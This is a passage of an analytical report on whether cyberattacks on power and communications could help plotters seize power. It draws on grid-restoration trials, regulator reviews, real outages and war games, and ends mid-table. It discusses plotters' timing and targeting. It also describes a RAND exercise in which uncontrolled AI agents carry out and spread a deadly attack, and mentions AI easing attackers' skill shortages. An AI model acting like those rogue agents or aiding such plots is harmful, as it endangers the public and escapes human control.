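Bloomberg Businessweek suggests that attackers who kept interrupting a restart could stretch a blackout from hours to weeks. The trials partly support this, since a restored grid went down again on live equipment, but the estimate of weeks is an extrapolation. On a real grid, the attackers would have to keep their access while hundreds of engineers looked for it, and each new interruption would show the engineers where to look.

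The last trial, in October 2020, ran for five days and involved three model utilities that had to supply one another. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, a job the researchers had done in earlier trials. DARPA reports that the tools could catch threats on the grid but doesn't give a restoration time.

### Liberty Eclipse

The Department of Energy has used the name Liberty Eclipse for several quite different exercises, so its figures are easy to misread. In December 2016 it was a discussion exercise. C4ISRNET's *DOE's Liberty Eclipse shows potential effects of cyberattack on U.S. power grid* (2017) reports that some Americans in the scenario could lose access to safe water, petrol and shops for up to three weeks. That figure was written into the scenario, not measured in the trials on Plum Island. In 2018 the name covered both a tabletop exercise in October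 and the DARPA trial in November. The department then took over the work on Plum Island, and Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, dates its first full-scale edition to 2022.

The recent editions are live-fire exercises on energised equipment. Six utilities took part in 2023, and the 2025 edition had more than 250 participants and six scenarios, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025). Teams defended working substations against attacks that included ransomware, power fluctuations and stress on the equipment. They could bring their own hardware and settings, so a utility might discover a weakness that also exists on its own grid.

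The Liberty Eclipse exercises could produce good data on recovery, but the Department of Energy hasn't published any restoration times. The exercises' format would also make such times harder to interpret. The department's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024) explains that after each period of attacks, the red team told the defenders what it had done, and they discussed how the utilities had responded. Staff probably learn much more this way than from a contest. But the discussions interrupt the recovery, and by the second round the defenders know more about their attackers than a real victim would.

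### From 17 substations to a national grid

Some of the work in a national restart hardly exists on a grid as small as Plum Island's, where a few people can remember the whole system of 17 substations. DARPA notes that engineers who lose their control software can spend weeks building models by hand for tens of thousands of points on the grid. A prototype from Carnegie Mellon University cuts this to minutes.

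National transmission lines also differ physically from a 13.2-kilovolt line, which supplies a neighbourhood. They run at hundreds of kilovolts over long distances, and energising a long line with few customers on it can push the voltage dangerously high. After a long outage, every heater and refrigerator in a newly reconnected block of customers also starts at once.

More than 100 people gathered for the 2018 trial, including specialists who had built the tools. Defense One points out that in a real blackout a small number of experts would have to travel between sites, and some utilities might wait days for them. The participants on Plum Island also returned each evening to hotels on Long Island that had electricity.

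In other ways the trial was harder than the first day of a real attack, when most backup batteries would still be charged. The trial's red team could also concentrate on a few substations that the operators were bound to need. A large grid offers more than one route for restoring power, and crews can restart several areas at once, so a grid with a hundred times as many substations won't take a hundred times as long to restart. But there is no reason to expect it to take the same time either, so the Plum Island results can't be scaled up into a national estimate.

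### What utilities expect without their computers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, has reviewed restoration plans with NERC several times. The reviews cover real utilities but rely mostly on documents and interviews.

FERC (2016) examined nine utilities and grid operators and found their plans mostly thorough and highly detailed, but it was less satisfied with the testing. Operators must test that a blackstart generator will start, but the required test doesn't show whether it can energise the other equipment the plan depends on. The review also warned that companies may assume suppliers will have replacement computer hardware ready, without considering that they might need to recover several critical systems from the same supplier at once. A flaw in a widely used product could therefore make an attack easier and also slow recovery,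 because every victim would be asking the same manufacturer for help.

A year later FERC (2017) asked eight utilities how they would recover from a blackout if they had also lost SCADA, the computer system through which operators monitor and control distant equipment. All eight said they could still carry out their plans. Their blackstart generators don't need SCADA to start, and power station staff can control the frequency locally. But the utilities would need many more people at substations to do the work by hand. In some control rooms, staff would follow progress by sticking coloured pins into paper diagrams.

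All eight utilities estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout might take more than a day, and probably longer without SCADA. Nobody timed a restart to check these estimates. FERC had chosen the utilities partly because they seemed competent and had experience of blackouts or severe weather, so a typical company might take longer. Most of the eight hadn't included the loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises, although a few had begun to.

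The review also describes what might take the extra time. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but a substation without its own generator may have no power for its controls by the time a crew is ready to reconnect it. Most of the utilities expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. Another company pointed out that its fuel supplier's lorries might be parked behind garage doors that need electricity to open. Crews would also need food and somewhere to sleep in areas where the hotels had no power.

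One of the utilities' answers bears directly on what happened at Plum Island. If a cyberattack had disabled SCADA and engineers weren't sure they had dealt with the cause, the utilities said they might keep the restored areas separate from one another. A second attack could then bring down one area without bringing down the others. The return to normal would be slower, because isolated areas can't share spare generation.

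The most useful evidence on whether blackstart generators would work comes from Winter Storm Elliott, which tested the equipment itself in the eastern United States in December 2022. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 generating units designated for blackstart, with a total capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages during the storm. Of these, 119 ran on natural gas. In Texas, by contrast, the grid operator had checked that it had enough blackstart generators "through simulations and models", according to FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023).

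This measured outcome is bad, but it doesn't show how many units were out at the same time, or whether the rest could have restarted the grid, because the grid never went down. A blackout in very cold weather could still last much longer than the plans assume. Attackers who can wait for a cold spell would benefit, but those whose date depends on an election or a troop movement can't choose the weather.

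### Three real events

In December 2015 attackers cut off power to customers of three electricity distribution companies in western Ukraine. *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports that more than 230,000 people lost power. Sobczak reports that crews restored supply within hours by going out to the equipment, and Bloomberg Businessweek puts the outage at six hours.

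The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was an accident. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including poor voltage control. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and restoration took 12 to 16 hours. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight restarted areas running within about three hours, although some blackstart attempts failed at first.

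The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-incident team, describes how attackers damaged equipment at wind and solar farms across the country in December 2025. The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a large heat and power plant, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the attackers had also stopped a steam turbine at a smaller plant. Operators there began the recovery while the intruders were still active in the network, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant* (2026).

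| Event | Cause | Extent | Time to restore supply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack on three distribution companies | More than 230,000 people without power | About 6 hours | ThaiCERT; Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Accident involving voltage control and generators disconnecting | All demand on both mainland grids, about 31,500 megawatts | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | ENTSO-E; Digital Substation |
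| Poland, December 2025 | Coordinated destructive cyberattack | At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators; one turbine stopped at a plant heating 50,000 people's homes | Customers kept their supply; the plant had a short outage | CERT Polska; The Hacker News |

The Iberian times are for the transmission network, so some customers will have waited longer or shorter. The month without power in the Plum Island scenario is about 45 times as long as Spain's 16 hours. The utilities' estimate of more than a day looks reasonable compared with the Iberian times, and perhaps a little cautious.

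None of the three events combined a dead national grid with an attacker who stayed to disrupt the restart. The Ukrainian crews were reconnecting customers to a grid that was still running, so they didn't need a blackstart. Spain did need one, but nobody was feeding its operators false readings, and it could reconnect to the rest of Europe. Recovery in a combined case might well take longer than it did in Ukraine or Spain, but there is no measured example to show how much longer.

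### Repairs that need new equipment

The Ukrainian and Iberian outages ended within a day because most of the equipment that carries electricity still worked and operators could switch it back on. Switching can't restore a generator or transformer that has been wrecked.

The Aurora test of 2007 showed that a cyberattack can cause this kind of damage. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands through its control equipment. They had installed this one machine for the test, and they were testing whether they could damage it, not how quickly anyone could replace it. Replacement time depends mostly on whether a spare is available. Another diesel generator might arrive by lorry, whereas a large transformer without a spare could take many months to replace.

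The Polish attack falls between these cases. In a report quoted by The Record, the security company Dragos said the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair". But much of the destroyed equipment was for monitoring and controlling the wind and solar farms, which kept generating power without it.

The number of devices an attack destroys is a poor guide to how long people will be without power, because an attack can ruin equipment at dozens of sites without causing a blackout or black out a city without breaking anything.

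Plotters may not want lasting damage. Unlike a hostile state, they would have to govern the country if they won, and the public would blame them for every week that wrecked transformers left it without electricity. This is one reason to expect an attack on the day they try to seize power to aim for a reversible outage, and engineers have ended outages of that kind within a day.

### Why a few hours might be enough

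Grid operators regularly deal with storm outages worse than six hours without power for 230,000 people. Utilities prepare for outages lasting days or weeks because fuel, water and medical supplies then run short. By that standard, all three real events were mild or moderate.

If, as Davidson argues, a coup succeeds once enough soldiers believe that it has, a telephone network restored by morning may come back too late for a general to contradict the plotters. A country could restore its grid faster than any exercise has assumed and still have been without communications while the coup was being decided.

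But communications can continue after the electricity fails. Suppose the power goes out at midnight and the batteries on mobile masts last four hours. If electricity returns at six in the morning, the masts are out of service for only two hours. If it takes 16 hours, as it did in Spain, they are out for 12. The blackout is less than three times as long, but the masts are out of service for six times as long. Places with their own generators, which should include most military headquarters, might never lose contact with one another. Adding a few hours of battery life could help a government stay in contact as much as restarting the grid a few hours sooner.

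The order of restoration also matters. The published times measure how long it takes to restore the whole transmission network, but a government could ask for its ministries and main broadcaster to be reconnected first. The emergency order at Plum Island gave this priority to a single building. A president who was behind the plot could use the same authority to have the plotters' buildings reconnected first.

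Plotters would also find it hard to make an outage last as long as they needed. Crews might restore power to the capital in one hour or in ten, and the plotters couldn't know which when they set their timetable. They could try to keep control by attacking the restart, as the red team did on Plum Island, but that depends on the equipment still obeying commands from the network. Crews would take most of that control away by disconnecting the equipment and working the switches by hand.

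## War games about what attackers need and how leaders respond

The Plum Island trials began with the grid already down, but war games can cover the planning before an attack and leaders' decisions after it. In some, specialists play the attackers and work out how much money, time and help they would need. In others, players act as a country's leaders and choose a response, often before they know who attacked.

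### Digital Pearl Harbor

In July 2002 the US Naval War College and the consultancy Gartner held a three-day game called Digital Pearl Harbor. About 100 experts from industry and government took part, and 20 of them played a terrorist cell with $200 million to spend and five years to prepare, according to Harrington (2003), in *Experts*. The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002) describes the attackers as engineers, programmers and mathematicians, many with doctorates and decades of practical experience. They worked in four teams, one each for telecommunications, the internet, electricity and finance. They aimed to cause a crisis of public confidence big enough to shift the balance of power, rather than mass destruction.

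Route Fifty's *War college calls a digital Pearl Harbor doable* (2002) makes clear that the organisers assumed the $200 million and the five years rather than estimating what such an attack would require, so the game doesn't show that $100 million would have been too little. Craig Koerner, who taught war gaming at the college, pointed out that attackers wouldn't need a state to provide $200 million. But the game also gave them access to state-level intelligence, so it doesn't show that they could have managed without a state's help.

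The teams' own judgements are more informative. The table combines the accounts in The Register and Route Fifty.

| Target | What attackers would need | What they could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Perhaps 200 people and a great deal of money | A brief collapse in capacity, with some parts of the network out for days, weeks or months |
| Electricity | Physical attacks as well as cyber ones, and insiders to reach some control systems | A spreading blackout in one large metropolitan area, but not across the whole grid |
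| Finance | Up to several years of covert planning | A loss of public confidence that would begin 30 to 45 days after the attack |
| Internet | A small number of skilled people, with an assumed $50 million and six months | Spreading failures for a few days |

People who ran the same game described its result very differently. Gartner's French Caldwell told an audience in Sydney that it had proved a cyberattack feasible, according to IT World Canada's *Cyber-threat more than just a game*. Caldwell's colleague Richard Hunter said the idea of the country collapsing "with one keystroke is clearly false", and Harrington reports that the attackers "didn't do well". In Route Fifty's account, Koerner called the scenario "too plausible for comfort", but in The Register's account, Koerner thought lasting nationwide damage was virtually impossible.

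These statements differ mostly in what counts as success. A blackout in one large city would support Caldwell's view, but Hunter could still say that the United States had not collapsed.

The game's evidence consists of expert opinions about what would work, because nobody carried out the plans and measured the results. Computer Crime Research Center (2003) calls the game "unscripted", so the planners did not write the outcomes beforehand. Route Fifty reports that a panel of experts checked whether the proposed attacks were realistic. The opinions are probably better than most, since the teams had to work out the details and defend them to the panel.

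A group trying to seize power would judge the four results differently from terrorists. The telephone result looked like a failure in 2002 because service would soon return, but a brief collapse in the right few hours might be enough to keep a general from contradicting the plotters. The electricity result would also look better to them, since they may care about only one metropolitan area, the capital. The attack on finance would be almost useless to them, because a crisis that begins a month or more later, on an unpredictable date, can't support a takeover planned for a particular morning.

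The Register also doubted that even coordinated disruption would cause a crisis of confidence, because cities cope with blizzards that cut power and communications for days. This is a good objection to the organisers' scenario but a weaker one to the seizure-day claim, which needs officials and soldiers to be out of contact for a while, whether or not the public panics.

Casey Dunlevy, a former US intelligence officer quoted by Harrington, thought a "digital Pearl Harbor" unlikely but expected terrorists to use computers to make a physical attack worse, for example by disabling emergency telephone lines after a bombing. A coup that combined troops with a cyberattack would work in a similar way. The cyberattack would need to achieve much less than the one in the 2002 game, because soldiers would carry out most of the coup.

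### What has changed since 2002

Of the things attackers need, skilled labour has probably changed the most. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that AI will make large cyberattacks more feasible mainly by easing the shortage of expert attackers. An AI model's unaided success against the hardened Zero Energy network supports this, although no security team was defending that network.

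The shortage matters for secrecy as well as skill. The Register doubted that a plot of this size could stay secret for five years, and David Fraley of the telecommunications team made a similar point. If each of 200 people had a one in 1,000 chance every year of giving the plot away, by accident or on purpose, it would have about a 37 percent chance of staying secret for five years. With 20 people and six months of preparation, the chance would be 99 percent. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has shown that 20 people with AI could do the work of those 200. But the comparison shows how much plotters could gain by cutting both the number of people and the preparation time.

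The need for expertise is only one of the limits that have kept cyberattacks from having broad and lasting effects. Sulmeyer also lists the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do and of working within complicated classification rules. Those rules wouldn't apply to a private group, but they could hinder a plot inside an army. Poor prediction would be a serious problem for either, because plotters have to coordinate the cyberattack with the movements of people who are risking their lives. AI might help by simulating the effects beforehand, but the plotters' knowledge of the target would limit the simulation's accuracy.

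Remote access has also reduced the need for insiders at some companies. John Dubiel of the electricity team thought attackers could reach some control systems from outside but would have to recruit employees to reach others. Many of the Minnesota water systems attacked in July 2026 had equipment exposed to the internet. Attackers may still need an insider at better-protected companies, since CISA's red team never got into the water operator's control network even with employees' help.

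Cloud services have created a kind of target that hardly existed in 2002, when the teams in Digital Pearl Harbor planned their attacks sector by sector. That approach made sense when a bank and a telephone company each ran most of their own computers. If both now rent computing from the same provider, an attacker who got deep enough into that provider could cause a common-mode failure that affects both, avoiding much of the work of attacking them separately. However, the provider is probably much harder to break into than an average customer, and once its engineers found the fault, they could fix it for everyone. Many control systems don't run in the cloud, so attackers would still need another way to stop them.

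Other constraints from 2002 still apply. Dubiel expected repairs to begin immediately, so the attack on the grid would have to do its damage within hours. According to an older commentary in The Strategist, an Australian publication on security policy, attackers who want to cripple infrastructure on a large scale have to keep hidden access to many different networks, possibly for years. AI can reduce the work on each network, but not the need to stay hidden. Koerner also noticed that the different attacks could conflict with each other. The 2002 attackers would have attacked the internet last because they needed it for everything else, and a group that wants to broadcast its victory has a similar reason to keep some communications working.

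Physical attacks may also remain easier than cyberattacks. Fraley said that bombing a Manhattan manhole would be far easier than a cyberattack on the telephone network and still fairly destructive. Plotters who already command soldiers could send them to a telephone exchange, so a cyberattack would be most useful at places the soldiers couldn't reach in time.

### Pressure on Taiwan

Recent games have mostly dealt with a conflict between China and the United States over Taiwan. DiMolfetta's *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (October 2026) describes a simulated cyber conflict whose organisers concluded that Washington needs to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan's government without starting open war. Novinky's *USA nejsou připravené na čínské kyberútoky na Tchaj-wanu* (2026), a Czech account, adds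 that the organisers thought the United States was better prepared for a Chinese military operation, which they considered less likely.

This is a judgement about whether the United States is ready to respond, and is only weak evidence of how likely the attacks are to work. Putting pressure on a government is also easier than seizing power. Beijing could disrupt Taiwan's services for a week, stop, and try again a month later, and it would gain something from any concession by Taiwan's government. People plotting to seize power in their own country need the existing government to lose control, and they may not get a second chance.

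Taiwan's officials have rehearsed something closer to a collapse of public order. AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) describes a 2026 exercise in which more than 370 government and military officials faced a Chinese blockade, an earthquake, hijacked television broadcasts, sabotaged infrastructure, a run on the banks and civil unrest, followed by a full-scale invasion. The planners wrote this sequence, so it isn't evidence that an attack on infrastructure would lead to a bank run. But the hijacked broadcasts resemble the announcement plotters make in a coup, and officials who have practised correcting one may be able to do it faster in a real crisis, whoever is behind it.

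CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes another Taiwan game, in which a bipartisan group played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent's training drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Taiwan was effectively under quarantine and American intelligence was detecting preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks the US military would need. Each side had a limited supply of tokens to divide among ten possible targets, including ports, freight rail and airports.

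With tokens, players must choose between spreading a limited effort thinly over ten targets and concentrating it on two, which leaves the other eight working. GridEx and Cyber Storm scripts leave out this choice. But the designers decide how many tokens each side gets and how much a player can do with each one. Like the $200 million in 2002, the attackers' budget is an assumption, and a game with twice as many tokens could make the same attacker look much more dangerous.

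### Choosing a response without knowing who attacked

RAND has studied how leaders might respond to a large attack whose source is unclear. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

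In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power services. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to recommend a response even though the government doesn't yet know who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are still spreading.

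Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. One group had a single official among its 12 players, while all 11 players in another were current or former officials.

In every run, the players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- **China.** Players said that they would consider the attack an act of war and respond assertively, to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
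- **Terrorists.** They might want a broad international coalition that included China.
- **A rogue AI.** They would need to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since a government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. The prospect of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

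The players discussed attribution because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked them to consider it. Their different conclusions about who was responsible led to incompatible responses, and this finding is more useful because it came from the players' own reasoning. It would probably hold for many real crises, although players acting as advisers can recommend a confrontation with China more lightly than real advisers can.

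The players also identified several capabilities that the government lacked or that they doubted it had:

- **Selective shutdown.** Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines or cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that make and operate them.
- **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks.** The government would have to work out what an AI model was doing and who had launched it. Players noted that most of the people with the relevant skills work for private companies.
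- **Resilience.** They wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.
- **A plan.** They thought the government had not worked out in advance how to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down.

This list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the players had no time to prepare and a dozen people may not have known about a plan that exists in some department. Many players also thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but that judgement depended on the scenario's premise about how far the AI had spread.

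### Why repeated games are better evidence

If players in a single war game retaliate, it may be because the attack was severe, because one forceful person persuaded the others, or because they wanted to see what would happen next. Running the game again with different people shows whether the decision recurs. RAND ran its game four times, and attribution was central both for a group made up mostly of junior analysts and for one made up entirely of officials, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on one set of players.

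But repetition alone can't show what caused a decision. Researchers also have to change one condition and keep the others the same. In an invented example, 40 teams face the same blackout, and 20 of them also receive convincing evidence that a foreign state caused it. If 15 of the teams with the evidence retaliate and only 6 of the others do, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in a hundred such experiments. The teams must be assigned at random, because otherwise the more aggressive players might have ended up in the group that received the evidence.

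RAND's four runs all used essentially the same scenario, with small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion, so they weren't an experiment of this kind. A set of crisis scenarios on The Republic of Agora (2025) comes closer, because the scenarios differ in the number of deaths, the confidence of the attribution and the adversary. In one, a cyberattack on the US grid leaves millions without heat in winter and contributes to a few deaths. Private security firms blame Russia, but American intelligence agencies haven't reached a conclusion. In another, China disrupts US military communications, with more deaths and slightly better attribution. If players responded more strongly to China, it would be unclear whether they were reacting to the deaths, the evidence or the country.

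The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game about when the US military should become involved in cyberattacks on private infrastructure. The game started from the hypothesis that the answer would depend on similar variables, namely the attack's effects, its target and the attacker. Attacks were most likely to become a national security incident when they hit civilian nuclear facilities or sectors with strong links to the rest of the economy, where the damage cascaded and sometimes put lives at risk. The game provides evidence about which attacks would draw in the military, but not that failures would spread in this way, since no real system failed.

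*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a crisis game with 580 players. The game varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the other side's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of vulnerability, because it encouraged players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams were more inclined to give subordinates authority in advance or to automate decisions.

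The result about confidence may also apply to coup plotters, although a nuclear crisis between states is very different from a coup. People who believe they have a reliable way to silence the government might act too soon, then discover that it doesn't work as they expected. Their confidence could therefore make a seizure-day attack more likely without making it more likely to succeed.

AI players such as CSIS's Red Kraken could make games much easier to repeat, since an agent can play the same opening hundreds of times, which experienced officials can't do. CSIS recommends games that vary the conditions. The results would depend on how closely the agent's choices resembled those of a real government. If every run starts with a successful attack, repeating the game provides no new evidence about whether the attack would work.

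### When players can't assume a legitimate government

In the games about leaders' decisions, the main adversary is a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI, and the players know who their own government is. The advisers in RAND's game disagree about what to recommend, but they all work for the same president. In the grid scenario on The Republic of Agora, rumours on social media blame the oil industry or environmental activists, so there are domestic suspects, but the government's authority remains intact.

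During a seizure of power, attribution would matter less to some of the most important people. A colonel who receives contradictory orders from the defence minister and the chief of staff needs to know which order is lawful, and can often decide that without knowing who attacked the grid. Attribution might also come too late, since RAND's players learned who was responsible after a week, and by then a coup would probably have succeeded or failed.

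Attribution matters much more if the head of state is secretly behind the attack, as in Forethought's scenario. RAND's players were ready to treat a Chinese attack as an act of war, so a leader with convincing false evidence might persuade advisers to support emergency measures without any of them joining the plot. But the players also wanted to establish who was responsible before choosing between incompatible responses. A leader who couldn't answer advisers' questions about this might meet resistance, especially if private security firms published different conclusions.

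Some of the capabilities that RAND's players wanted would also be riskier if the responders included insiders. A government able to shut down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure across the country could stop a rogue AI, but a plotter with the same authority could use it against opponents. Players discussing shutdown switches in two of the runs raised concerns about civil rights and security. A government that relies on an AI company to analyse an attack couldn't trust the analysis if the company's leaders were behind the attack, as in another of Forethought's scenarios. Resilient infrastructure and backup communications carry less of this risk, particularly if several institutions control them independently.

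An insider could delay a response for several hours without doing anything obviously disloyal, by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In the RAND exercise, a player who did this would have seemed sensible because attribution was uncertain. Giving subordinates authority in advance, as Schneider's vulnerable teams tended to do, would help loyal commanders act when they couldn't reach the capital, but it would also give a disloyal commander a legal excuse to act alone.

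Researchers could study some of this with the methods they already use. They could give many teams of officers and officials the same blackout and the same contradictory orders, let half the teams telephone someone they trust, and record whose orders each team followed and how long it took to decide. Comparing the two groups would give direct evidence on the sixth step by showing how much a loss of communications changes the decision to obey. The game would probably understate the effect of fear, since players can defy a fictional junta without risking prison.

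## What the exercises add to an estimate of feasibility

An experiment with contradictory orders would show how officers behave when they know that nobody will arrest them. Its value as evidence, like that of GridEx and Cyber Storm, depends on how much anyone can learn about the world from a designed event.

### The dispute over games as evidence

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that a game gives players a "synthetic experience". Players have to act on what they hear and live with the consequences, so they remember the lesson better than if they had read it. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But Perla and McGrady concede that a game FEMA held in July 2004 doesn't seem to have helped it respond to Hurricane Katrina.

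A game can train people well even if its scenario is unrealistic. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that researchers can also use games to study rare events, for which other evidence is hard to find. A coup supported by a cyberattack would certainly be one. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, lists their four reasons for expecting people to behave more realistically in a game than in a survey: players become absorbed in the scenario, the more senior ones resemble real decision-makers, players have to deal with one another, and they face the results of their own choices.

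Tecott replies that being more realistic than a survey doesn't make a game realistic enough. Players who order a strike in a game know that it won't destroy a real city. The people who decide the results of players' moves also have much influence over the game. They often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes push the game in the direction they want.

A single assumption by the designers can have the same effect. In Dark Winter, a 2001 game about a smallpox attack, the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Perla and McGrady consider this rate a mistake because it made the outbreak virtually unstoppable. At that rate, one case leads to 100,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with 243 if each person infects three others. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, told Congress that the players had been desperate and that the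 country was unprepared. The players may well have been desperate, but the size of the epidemic was scripted, like the length of a GridEx blackout.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, makes the fullest case for caution. Rubel, who then chaired the Naval War College's war-gaming department, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can at best point to possibilities and to some likely causes and effects. One reason is that umpires often work backwards from a result they need. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same class are sunk, which suggests a weakness in the ship. In one game the umpires had assessed the ship's defences closely, but in the other they sank ships so that commanders would have losses to report. The second result doesn't support the first, because its sinkings had nothing to do with the ship's defences. GridEx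 planners cut off the power for a similar reason, to give executives something to discuss.

Rubel also thinks that an event whose only data are the participants' remarks isn't a game. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". By this standard, the GridEx executive tabletop and RAND's Robot Insurgency are discussions rather than games, and their results deserve less weight.

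That seems right for predictions about who would win, but too strict for facts that participants already know or can check. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports one example, the GridEx VI players' warning about communications and restoration. Rubel describes a similar case, in which a state emergency agency learned during a game that it had to request federal help formally, a requirement that applied whatever happened in the scenario.

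Rubel makes another exception for games in which players have to pass real messages and orders to each other. The command and control in these games is real, so researchers can treat it as experimental data. The time officials take to reach a telephone company could count as evidence even if the blackout that prompted the call is fictional. But most games are played only once, so the data usually come from a single trial.

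Perla answers the critics in an essay in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), by Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues. Perla argues that analysts who dismiss games for lack of rigour ask whether every result follows logically from a cause, when it matters more whether the insight proves correct in the real world. Perla also writes that people, rather than games, make predictions. People also learn from real events that happened only once, such as the German victories of 1940.

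This is a good defence of using games to generate ideas, but it is less helpful for judging the seizure-day claim, because the real-world test Perla proposes would be an attempted coup. The comparison with 1940 also leaves out the important fact that no umpire decided that France would fall.

Another answer to Rubel is to run better games. In *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021), Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer favour experimental games, which researchers can repeat under controlled conditions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues caution against using games for prediction, but Tecott thinks they may be claiming too little for their own method. If a well-designed game, played many times, shows what causes a behaviour, it should also change a researcher's estimate of how likely that behaviour is.

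### How far a result should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio expresses how much an estimate should change. It is the probability of a result if the attack is feasible, divided by the probability of the same result if it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if feasible ÷ probability of the result if not feasible)

An estimate of feasibility needs a specific definition of "feasible". It might mean, for example, that 20 people with the best available AI could keep most of a capital's important institutions out of service for six hours.

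Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a small group could carry out a simultaneous infrastructure attack. They then read that a simulated cyberattack blacked out half a continent in GridEx. The planners would have scripted that blackout whether or not a small group could cause one, so its probability is 1 in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore also 1, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent, even after eight editions of the exercise.

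Planners may have seen secret intelligence about attackers. If it led them to write harsher scripts, a harsh script would have a ratio slightly above 1. But planners also write harsh scripts to strain the players, and a reader can't tell which reason applied.

A measured detection failure is different because the defenders could have succeeded. Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical organisation would miss a red team 80 percent of the time if the attack is feasible and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 2 (80 divided by 40) and raises the estimate of feasibility from 10 to 18 percent. A detection has a likelihood ratio of one third (20 divided by 60) and lowers the estimate from 10 percent to just under 4 percent.

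CISA's paired tests of 2026 produced one result that raises the estimate and one that lowers it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that security software raised alerts at both organisations, and that the water operator's staff acted on alerts of only medium severity. The result therefore depended on whether people responded, which the organisers had not decided beforehand. With the invented figures, the two results have a combined likelihood ratio of two thirds and lower the estimate to about 7 percent. Someone who had heard only about the government body would have raised it to 18 percent.

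This calculation treats the two results as independent evidence, but the same red team tested both organisations using nearly the same methods. An unusually good red team would have made both look weak.

The same problem can distort an estimate much more when people count repeated opinions. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more games it appeared in, although the same senior experts kept attending and tended to make the same comments. If an expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 2, hearing it from the same person at five games should raise a 10 percent estimate only to 18 percent. Treating it as five independent warnings would raise the estimate to 78 percent.

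Selective publication can also make a measured result almost useless as evidence. Suppose an agency runs 20 tests and publishes only one, in which the defenders noticed nothing. It would almost certainly have such a case whether defenders miss 80 percent of intrusions or 40 percent, so the likelihood ratio for those two rates is close to 1. CISA isn't that selective, since it published the water operator's success, but outsiders don't know how many tests it left out.

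A detection failure is also evidence about only one of the six steps. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the plan would have a 1.6 percent chance of success. Raising the chance of staying hidden to 90 percent, with the rest unchanged, would bring that to 2.8 percent. The overall probability can therefore remain low despite a striking result about one step, and it is better to revise the estimate for that step and then multiply the six probabilities.

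### The evidence for each step

For each step, the table lists who has measured it, who has assumed it, and whether the known biases make it look easier or harder for attackers than it would be.

| Step | Who measured it | Who assumed it | Direction of the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
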